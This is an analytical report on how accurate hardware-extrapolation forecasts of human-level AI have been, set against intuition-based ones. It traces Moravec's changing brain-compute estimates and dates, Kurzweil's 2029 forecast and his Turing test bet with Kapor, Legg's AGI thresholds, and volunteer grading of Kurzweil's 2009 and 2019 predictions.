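# Comparing the accuracy of hardware-based and intuition-based forecasts of human-level AI

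## The two kinds of forecast and the question of which did better

Human-level AI means a machine that can do the intellectual work people can do. People have published dates for its arrival since the 1950s, often based on their own sense of how fast the research was moving. A smaller group reasoned from hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, considered how much computing a human brain does and predicted when computers would do as much at a reasonable price. Were their dates more accurate than those of researchers who relied on intuition?

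Opinions of the hardware approach differ. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave it very little weight, partly because most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, credited the approach with a "surprisingly good track record". Both could be right, because Muehlhauser was judging the reasoning and the AI Futures Project the results, and weak reasoning can still lead to an accurate forecast. But the AI Futures Project compared the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg with what their contemporaries "probably would have said". Some of those contemporaries' actual forecasts survive in print and are a better basis for comparison.

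### Hardware extrapolation in three steps

A hardware extrapolation starts from a brain estimate, a figure for the computing power needed to match a human brain. The forecaster then projects a trend in price-performance, the amount of computing a fixed sum of money buys, to find the year when that much power becomes affordable. An arrival rule links that year to the year of human-level AI. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives numerical estimates for this argument.

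Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, nerve tissue whose job engineers had partly reproduced in robot vision. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) instructions per second for the whole brain. He assumed efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Simulating every neuron would probably take more instructions per second.

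To find the trend, Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 bought, using 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. By his account, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He expected the largest supercomputers to pass the brain estimate within about a decade, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason why anyone would devote one to imitating a single person. Basing the forecast on a $1,000 machine instead moved the date to the 2020s.

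Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, wrote that the growth of computing power determines how quickly intelligent machines arrive.

The whole argument fits in a formula:

year of human-level AI = starting year + D × log₂(B ÷ C) + L

B is the brain estimate, C is the computing power that the chosen sum buys in the starting year, and D is the doubling time in years. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from C to B. L is the delay between having the hardware and having human-level AI, which the simplest arrival rule sets at zero. A rough starting point is the 500 million instructions per second that Moravec said were available to an individual AI program in 1998. The brain estimate is 200,000 times larger, or about 17.6 doublings away. The forecast date is about 2016 if computing power doubles every year, 2024 if it doubles every 18 months, and 2033 if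 it doubles every two years.

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, so even a large error in that estimate moves the date relatively little. If the true figure is 100 times higher, the forecast misses 6.6 doublings, or ten years at 18 months each. An error in L moves the date by its full amount, so if the software takes 30 years longer than the hardware, the forecast is 30 years too early.

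Other writers of the period used the same outline. The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, reviewed estimates of the brain's processing power and how long hardware would take to reach them, then discussed ways to create the software. He used this to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

### Units of computing and Moore's law

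Estimates of the brain's computing power are given in operations per second, where an operation is one elementary step of computation. Moravec used MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a single command to a processor. His estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second is 100 million MIPS. Later writers mostly use FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on numbers stored in a format that can hold fractions and very large values.

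FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, measures computing speed, while FLOP measures an amount of computing, such as the total used to train an AI system. A machine that runs at 10¹⁴ operations per second for a year performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations. The two measures are easy to confuse, but the question of when people can afford to *run* a brain-sized program is different from the question of when they can afford to *train* it.

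The conversion between MIPS and FLOPS depends on the processor and the program, but that uncertainty is small compared with the disagreement about how much computing power matching the brain requires. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, compared Moravec's figure with a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that emulating a brain as a network of spiking neurons would require 10¹⁸ FLOPS. The two figures differ by a factor of about 10,000, which is about 20 years of growth at one doubling every 18 months. Much of the gap probably comes from the difference in task, since copying the activity of neurons takes more computation than imitating what they achieve.

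Moore's law often stands in for the price-performance trend, but it describes only the number of components on a chip. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry, Gordon Moore, later of the chip maker Intel, predicted that year that this number would double every 12 months and reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the expected rate to a doubling every two years. The Alignment Forum's *Moore's Law* page traces the familiar figure of 18 months to the Intel executive David House, who was talking about the overall performance of chips.

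A hardware extrapolation depends on how much computing power money buys, and component counts measure only part of that. Cost fell steeply as the counts rose. In the 1975 text that WikiChip reproduces, Moore reported that the cost per function had dropped several thousand-fold. Moravec's own curve also covers mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes. It shows a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, or one doubling every four years and then one every two, mostly without chips.

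### Dates from judgement

An intuition-based forecast is a date that rests on a person's or panel's judgement of research progress, with no explicit model behind it. The AI Futures Project describes the process as considering many arguments, such as whether present methods can scale and what they still lack, and deciding how much weight to give each. The forecaster may know a great deal, but nobody else can examine the parts of the forecast to find which one is wrong.

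Hardware-based forecasts also rely on expert judgement, so they differ less from intuition-based forecasts than they seem to. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes a hypothetical expert who expects AI once computers reach a certain level of ability, and who uses Moore's law to predict when they will reach it. The reader still has to trust the expert that this level of computing will lead to AI.

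Moravec more or less conceded this. The economist Robin Hanson asked him whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest computer any researcher could get. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, also pointed out that many researchers thought their own problems were limited by a lack of encoded knowledge, not processing power. Moravec replied with a toy model that was based on what he called "my AI progress/computer power intuition" and so did not test it. In the model, 1,000 researchers start with computers a million times weaker than the brain estimate, and the cost of computing halves every year. They succeed only in year 20, when the hardware is ready.

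Every allowance for slow software that Muehlhauser had seen in hardware-based forecasts also appeared to come from intuition. His impression was that Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations had been well known for years and may have shaped many expert judgements. If so, some intuition-based forecasts rely indirectly on hardware extrapolation. The two kinds of forecast differ in degree, according to how much of the predicted date comes from measured quantities rather than personal judgement.

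Armstrong and colleagues cite research on expert performance that still gives reason to expect the difference to matter. It finds that experts judge well when they repeat a task often and get quick feedback, and nobody forecasting human-level AI has had either. It also suggests that experts often do better when they design a simple model and rely on its prediction.

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", progress that comes reliably from more work and resources, from insight, which needs new ideas and whose timing is much harder to predict. Growth in computing power is grind, so a forecast based on it deserves extra trust only if grind is enough to produce human-level AI. They thought few forecasters had made that case well.

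Armstrong and colleagues concluded that predictions from models were better than predictions from expert intuition alone, but this doesn't show that hardware-based forecasts are more accurate. Of their five case studies, only Kurzweil's predictions relied on hardware trends, and the ones they graded were about the technology of 2009, not the date of human-level AI. Model-based forecasts also include some that don't rely on hardware. A literature review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, sorted forecasts of human-level or transformative AI into model-based and judgement-based ones. Ajeya Cotra's model, which starts from estimates about the brain, had a median of 2052, while a model based on how long other research goals have taken had a median after 2100. The review also included a judgement-based survey of researchers that gave 2059, much closer to Cotra's date than the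 other model's median was.

### Mean, median and mode

The dates in that review are medians. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible years, and there is more than one way to boil the spread down to a single date. Suppose someone gives these probabilities:

| Year of arrival | 2025 | 2030 | 2040 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |

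The mode is the most likely year, 2025. The median is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, which is 2030. The mean is the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, which is 2041. If the forecaster moves the last 10% of the probability from 2100 to 2200, the mean rises to 2051, while the median and mode don't change.

Forecasts of human-level AI tend to have this lopsided shape because the event can't happen before the present but might happen very late. The mode is then usually the earliest date, followed by the median and then the mean. Legg published a mean and a mode, but surveys usually report medians, so comparing the published numbers directly can make forecasts seem to disagree when they don't, or hide a real disagreement.

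Surveys also average over people. Muehlhauser summarises a survey of the 100 most cited living AI scientists, in which each respondent gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI. The median answer was 2050, and the mean was 2072.

### Why grading is hard

Forecasters have been predicting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Moravec's 1998 paper similarly gives one date for the hardware and a later, less precise one for machines that match people at everything.

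Legg, one of the forecasters compared here, now uses two thresholds for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while "full AGI" can also achieve exceptional feats such as new scientific theories. Legg gave a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. So by his own definitions, human-level AI had not yet arrived.

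As of the observation date, December 2026, there is no agreement that human-level AI exists. A forecast of 2010 has missed, but forecasts of 2029 and 2060 are unresolved, so a simple tally of hits and misses can so far only count against people who named early years. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without resolved forecasts nobody can check how far to trust a given forecaster's probabilities.

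The forecasts people remember are also a poor sample of the forecasts people made. Armstrong and colleagues used a collection of 95 dated predictions made between 1950 and 2012. The predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years. With a spread that wide, a few predictions will land near any given year by luck, and later writers quote those few. The collection itself is lopsided. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a later version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

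The order of work largely follows from these difficulties. The forecasts come first, along with the definitions the forecasters used at the time, starting with Moravec, then Kurzweil and Legg, then researchers who relied on judgement. The brain estimate, the price-performance trend and the arrival rule then each need a separate check, because two errors can cancel and produce a date that looks accurate. Choosing which forecasts to count has to come before any scoring, and the choice should allow each forecaster to be compared with others who forecast in the same period with roughly the same information. The scoring method must also handle forecast dates that haven't passed yet.

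## What Moravec predicted between the 1970s and 1999

Moravec revised his forecast several times over about 25 years. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, and the machine he had in mind changed from one built in a crash project to a home computer. His date for human-level AI moved from the 1980s to about 2040. Most versions of the forecast give one date for adequate hardware and another for machines that match people, and the two are easy to confuse.

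### A crash programme in the 1970s

As a graduate student at Stanford, Moravec wrote programs that steered a robot by camera. The laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, ran about a million instructions per second and took minutes to process each view. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", as Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), a short history of his own forecasts.

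Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, argued that computers were about a million times too slow. He assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second. That comes to 40 × 10¹² bits per second, compared with roughly 10⁷ for a PDP-10 by a similar measure.

He checked this estimate against vision. He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations, such as edge detection, to a million-point image every second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He cut the figure to 100,000 because a program can skip operations it doesn't need. The visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so the whole brain again comes to about a million PDP-10s, or 10¹² instructions per second.

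Small computers nearly as powerful as a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 each, so a million of them would have cost a billion dollars. Moravec expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years, as microprocessors reached the mass market, and tenfold in the next five. The same power would then cost a million dollars.

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a version of an article for the science fiction magazine *Analog*, Moravec (1978) used this to forecast human-level AI. If software kept pace, machines that think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years, and fifteen years after that they would cost as little as a pocket calculator. In 2004 Moravec described the plan as an effort on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme, costing a few billion dollars. That is closer to the price of buying the processors immediately than to the million dollars he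 expected them to cost after ten years.

McCarthy answered the 1976 essay within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He pointed out that, on Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer model could do it in about nine hours. He argued that if brute force could solve vision, someone should already be able to demonstrate it, only slowly. Still, he allowed that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase in computing power.

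In his article, Moravec expected software to follow hardware closely, mainly because he thought fast hardware lets researchers find the right program sooner. To see whether a change to his own program had helped, he had to run it on tens of images, which took hours. Better methods that needed 10 or 100 times more computation would have taken days or weeks per test. This is a reason to expect faster hardware to speed up software development, but it doesn't show how closely software would follow.

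Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, predicted a later date. He now estimated that human-level AI would need 10,000 supercomputers at $10 million each, or $100 billion in total. With costs falling tenfold every five years, one $10 million machine would be powerful enough by the start of the 21st century. He thought specialised circuits could bring the price down to a year's salary within twenty years.

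The same article gives 2010 as the date for "truly smart machines", based on the pace of past milestones rather than on hardware. Moravec observed that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach people. Technology had produced electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and what he called semi-intelligent machines by 1980. Another thirty-year step gives 2010.

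### The 1988 book and the argument over its date

By the mid-1980s Moravec thought it unlikely that anyone would devote even a supercomputer to AI. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) re-estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, which he put at a billion operations per second. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain. If computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would have that much power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030.

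Readers disagree about what the book predicted. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a critique of using biology to predict when AI will arrive, includes an imaginary conversation in which the Moravec of 1988 projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". In the comments, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. He traced the date to the sentence about the supercomputer, and took the surrounding text to suggest something like 2010 to 2030, with broad error bars.

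Others pointed to the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68. One reader took it to mean human-level machines by 2028, and not only the hardware for them. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo then skimmed the book and read the forty years as a forecast of computing power in a personal computer. He also found what appeared to be a claim that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, but no prediction that was more precise or nearer in time.

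The book's opening sentence, quoted by Kirkus Reviews in 1988, supports the later dates: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." That means by 2038, though the first such robots would presumably appear earlier. Moravec's later summary, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), falls in between. It says the 1988 book predicted humanlike performance from $10,000 personal computers in forty years, which is 2028. That price is ten times the $1,000 in the book's sentence about 2030, a difference of about five years at one doubling every 18 months.

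The 2010 date in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* therefore looks wrong as a reading of the book. It matches only the date for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer, and Moravec had stopped expecting anyone to use one for AI. Christiano's range covers the period between the two hardware dates. The best-supported reading is that Moravec predicted human-level machines between roughly 2028 and 2038.

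### The retina calculation of 1998

Moravec's 1998 paper gives the retina 1,000 MIPS, the same billion operations per second as in 1988, but treats the brain as 100,000 times larger. The result is 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, ten times his 1988 estimate. The estimate rose because he compared volumes instead of counting neurons, and neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. *Rise of the Robots*, his 1999 article for *Scientific American*, compares weights instead. The retina's image-processing circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain 1,500 grams, a ratio of 75,000, which he rounded up to reach the same 100 million MIPS.

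The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who commented on the 1998 paper alongside Hanson, questioned whether the retina is typical of the brain. The retina is highly optimised, repetitive and nearly flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing for its size. Sandberg also preferred to compare the brain and retina by neuron count, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be too small, but this smaller ratio implies that it was too large.

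Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical of the brain, and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. He defended scaling by volume by arguing that evolution can make two small neurons about as easily as one twice their size. Brains should therefore maximize computation per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He accepted that the retina might do more or less computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, so his estimate could be too high or too low.

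Moravec offered two cross-checks of his estimate of the brain's computing power. One used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and a chess program on an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position. Multiplying the two gives about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain's computing power to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, in which case the near-even match supported the estimate.

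This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. A brain estimate of 10¹³ instructions per second would have required an efficiency of about one third, and an estimate of 10¹⁵ about one three-hundredth. Neither is clearly impossible. The match is mainly evidence against brain estimates below 3 million MIPS.

The other check compared the brain's memory with its processing speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS, the ratio that computers had kept through most of their history. But Moravec attributed the ratio in computers to what customers want to buy, which gives little reason to expect it in brains.

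### Why Moravec waited for cheap computers

Moravec expected AI to depend on cheap machines, partly because he considered a supercomputer too valuable to use for imitating one person. He thought machines with humanlike performance would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000".

Moravec found another reason in the history of AI research. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he blamed shrinking budgets. AI researchers had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Prices could hardly go lower, so from about 1990 researchers' computers began to improve as fast as everyone else's.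 He connected this with robots starting to drive across country and programs starting to recognise speech.

Hanson challenged this argument by asking whose computer determines the pace of AI progress. If it is the typical researcher's machine, a government could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it is instead the largest machine any researcher can get, the fact that the typical machine stayed at 1 MIPS for 30 years explains little. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a large parallel computer, before 1990.

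Moravec replied that few AI researchers could get access to a supercomputer, and that the results were disappointing when they did. In 1992, he tried to run his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but slow communication between the processors limited the program to about 40 MIPS. His desktop computer already provided 20 MIPS.

Moravec accepted part of Hanson's reasoning about concentrating resources. Taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would multiply each remaining site's computing power by 100, which he equated to about seven years of progress. But he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that, by Moravec's logic, the remaining sites would still be better off. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but maintained that computing power was the limit at the time.

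Moravec illustrated the trade-off between the number of researchers and their computing power with a toy model in which a thousand researchers succeed in year 20. If half of them lose their jobs and the rest get computers twice as powerful, the date moves to year 19. It moves to year 17 with 125 researchers and to year 14 with ten, each with a $10 million-a-year supercomputer. These dates hold only if the smaller groups can still make all the necessary discoveries, and Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error.

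Hanson wanted the model to include the number of trials needed, the cost of each trial, and how the number of trials varies with the number of researchers. Without those figures, the model can't show that the software will be ready when the hardware is. Hanson noted that if extra researchers never became less productive, the best plan would be to stop work immediately and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough.

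Moravec and Hanson also disagreed about knowledge. Moravec thought human intuition needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as fast processing, and Hanson asked whether faster computers would speed up the collection of that knowledge. Moravec gave no rate in reply. His forecast of human-level machines depended on a commercial robot industry that did not yet exist, which he hoped would eventually grow much larger than the information industry of the time and pay for the experiments and data gathering.

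Another commentator, David Villa, asked why someone shouldn't spend $20 million on a supercomputer just to prove that human-level AI was possible. Moravec answered that it would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that the people with the money saw no need for it. Computing power grew exponentially with time but only in proportion to spending, so he was happy to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

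### Dates for hardware and dates for machines

Moravec's remark about 2020, from April 1998, was informal and probably deserves less weight than his other forecasts. In the preface to his next book, dated the following month, he expected humanlike competence in $1,000 computers in forty years, or about 2038. In his 1998 paper, he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, but expected machines to match the hardest human skills, such as movement and social interaction, only "within another half century".

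Moravec gave the date of 2040 before the 1998 paper. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, recorded in a database of predictions at Elon University, he said that by 2040 "there will be no job people can do better than robots". According to the publisher's description of *Robot* (Moravec, 1999), the book the preface comes from, machines will reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050.

In a 1999 *Scientific American* article, Moravec expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040, and a later copy from the magazine has the same sentence. He also expected robots to surpass people "well before 2050". The article's subtitle doesn't match these forecasts, since it has robot brains only starting to rival human intelligence "by 2050", but an editor may have written it.

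Moravec's 2040 date comes from a schedule of four robot generations, each lasting about a decade. He expected robots with a lizard's abilities and 5,000 MIPS by 2010. Mouselike robots would need 100,000 MIPS, monkeylike robots 5 million and humanlike robots 100 million. To go from 5,000 to 100 million MIPS between 2010 and 2040, computing power would have to double about every two years, although Moravec reported that computing power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s. He also wrote that the millionfold gap between personal computers and the brain would close in 30 or 40 years "at the present pace", but annual doubling would close it in 20.

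The main versions compare as follows. The brain estimates are in instructions or operations per second.

| Text | Brain estimate | Machine and price | Date for the hardware | Date for human-level machines | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–78, ten-year version | 10¹² | Linked small processors, about $1 million | 1986–88 | 1986–88 | A crash programme, with software keeping pace |
| 1978, twenty-year version | 10¹² | $10 million computer | About 2000 | 2010, from the analogy with evolution | Someone writes the right programs |
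| 1988 book | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer; $1,000 personal computer | Before 2010; by 2030 | Common by 2038 | Computing costs keep falling at the same rate |
| 1998 paper and preface | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 home computer | 2020s | About 2038 to 2048 | AI improves with the computers researchers use |
| 1999 article | 10¹⁴ | Mass-produced robot | About 2029 to 2039 | 2040 in the text, 2050 in the subtitle | A commercial robot industry pays for development |

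Between 1978 and 1998 Moravec pushed back his forecast for human-level machines by about 50 years, from 1988 to 2038. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the hundredfold increase in his estimate of the brain's computing power explains about ten of those years. Lowering the price of the machine from a million dollars to a thousand explains another 15. Most of the rest seems to come from his slower schedule for building robots, so the brain estimate was not the main reason the forecast changed.

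In 1978, Moravec gave 2010 as the date for smart machines, based on an analogy with evolution. In 1988, he gave it as the latest date for a supercomputer with enough power, and in 1999 as the date for a robot with the mind of a lizard. His 2040 date comes from the 1990s and refers to machines that match people. None of these texts gives a range of 2010 to 2040, so anyone who attributes that range to Moravec is combining dates from different decades that refer to different things.

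In the 1998 preface, Moravec called the last schedule "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run" and expected to correct it too, in another book around 2008.

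## What Kurzweil and Legg predicted, and how their earlier claims turned out

Moravec repeatedly changed his predicted date for human-level AI, whereas Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, and Legg's predictions have stayed between 2025 and 2028 for about as long. Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts are unresolved, but both men also made claims with deadlines that have passed, and these give some evidence of how well they predict.

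### How Kurzweil arrived at 2029

In his first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds typed conversations with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil treats passing a demanding version of the test as proof of human-level AI. He narrowed this range to 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

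In his 1999 book, Kurzweil extrapolated from hardware trends to predict that a $4,000 computer would match the brain in 2019. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He also argued that price-performance was growing faster than exponentially, with the doubling time down to about a year by the late 1990s. A critic calculated in a blog post, *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), that even a desktop computer costing more than $10,000 in 2019 was about a thousand times too slow.

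Kurzweil's arrival rule puts the machine that passes the test ten years after the hardware, so L in the formula is 10. On his trend, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand brains by 2029. Hardware would have stopped being the obstacle long before then, so the date depends on how long the software takes.

Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which means scanning it in detail, working out what each region computes, and writing programs that do the same. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted brain-equivalent hardware for $1,000 by around 2020 and good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He supported the software date with a second trend, the improving resolution of brain scanners. But people can scan a brain in more detail without understanding how it works, so his estimate of when scans would lead to working software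 still rested on his judgement.

*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps 2029 as the date for human-level AI, although Kurzweil has lowered his estimate of the brain's computing speed to about 10¹⁴ operations per second. If computing power doubles every year, that reduction alone should bring the hardware date forward by more than seven years. Kurzweil also expected brain scans to guide the development of the software, but most progress up to 2024 came from training large neural networks on text and images, with little help from scans. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, he will have been right about the year despite being largely wrong about how the software would be developed.

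Kurzweil also presented the price trend as one case of a "Law of Accelerating Returns" that covers biological evolution and all technology. Armstrong and colleagues tested this law by asking whether it would have held if history had gone slightly differently. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed evolution by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have set back European technology, so they thought the law was almost certainly wrong. The narrower trend in computing, which is all a hardware extrapolation needs, did better on this test because it had continued through several changes of technology and few plausible accidents would have broken it.

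### The wager with Kapor

In 2002, Kurzweil bet on his predicted date of 2029 against Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus. *Bet 1* (2002) gives the disputed statement as 2029 arriving without any computer having passed the Turing test. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Kapor could imagine a machine winning a quiz show, but thought that human conversation draws on having a body, feelings and a life, which a computer would lack. He offered no model or date of his own, so the wager sets a hardware-based forecast against an intuition-based one on the same event, which is rare in this field.

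*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets strict rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer has to rank level with or above at least two of the three people.

Organisers of a 2014 event announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The Daily Dot explained that Kapor owed Kurzweil nothing, because the conversations lasted five minutes and the chatbot needed to fool only 30 percent of the judges. Kurzweil agreed and, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

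Outside forecasters have come to favour Kurzweil. In September 2025, 524 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 85% chance of yes on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). Traders on a smaller prediction market, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, gave him a 60% chance. That market resolves to yes only if the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, announces that Kurzweil has won, so some of the difference may reflect doubt that anyone will run the full test in time.

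If Kurzweil won the bet, that might not mean human-level AI had arrived by then, because the test covers only typed conversation. A computer could pass it and still be unable to carry out a months-long project or learn a new job the way a person does.

### Grading the predictions for 2009 and 2019

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* also describes what technology would be like in 2009 and 2019. Armstrong and colleagues split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them. Each volunteer went through the statements in a random order, rating them true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Kurzweil had clearly chosen 2009 because it was ten years away, so the graders accepted anything that had come true by 2011.

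The volunteers made 531 assessments, an average of 59 each. They judged the statement true in 27% of assessments, weakly true in 15%, weakly false in 14% and false in 32%, and couldn't decide in 11%. True and weakly true ratings together made up 42% of assessments. One volunteer graded all 172 statements and so supplied almost a third of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the figures by only about one percentage point.

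*Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), an earlier write-up of the same project, includes a second group of graders from a volunteering site called Youtopia. Their grading was harsher, but it was neither randomised nor blinded, so it deserves less weight.

Kurzweil rated 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%) in one count and 127 of 147 (86%) in another. Even if every undecided assessment went in his favour, the nine volunteers' figure would reach only 54%. Some of the gap may come from how the two sides divided the text into predictions. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, a grader who splits them finds four errors where Kurzweil might count one. But this can't easily explain a gap of over 40 percentage points, which Armstrong and colleagues took as a sign that Kurzweil makes poor use of feedback.

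In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Of the 46 volunteers, 34 returned a total of 3,078 assessments, and 24 of them graded the whole list. He asked them to judge the statements against the world as it stood in 2019, before the pandemic changed how people worked. The results were clearly worse, and about half of all assessments were a plain "false".

| Predictions | Graders | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
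|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| For 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| For 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Predictions about virtual reality accounted for much of Kurzweil's inaccuracy. The graders unanimously rejected five statements, including predictions that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that simulated touch would be widely available and fully convincing. They rated as most accurate the statement that a human underclass would still exist. Kurzweil also did better with a less obvious prediction, that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

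Two of the failed predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true within months because of the pandemic. The technology had been ready for years, but Kurzweil had misjudged when people would want to use it.

### What the grades show about 2029

Nobody knows how an average forecaster would have scored, because no one graded a rival's statements from 1999 the way volunteers graded Kurzweil's. Armstrong and colleagues thought many of his predictions were specific enough to make a score of 42% impressive. Their judgement is reasonable but subjective, because it is hard to tell in hindsight how surprising a prediction was.

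The scores also depend on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One grader marked the first statement false and the second true, so a failed forecast counted as half right. Many other statements follow from the same growth in computing power and would tend to succeed or fail together, so the 172 statements provide much less evidence than 172 independent predictions would.

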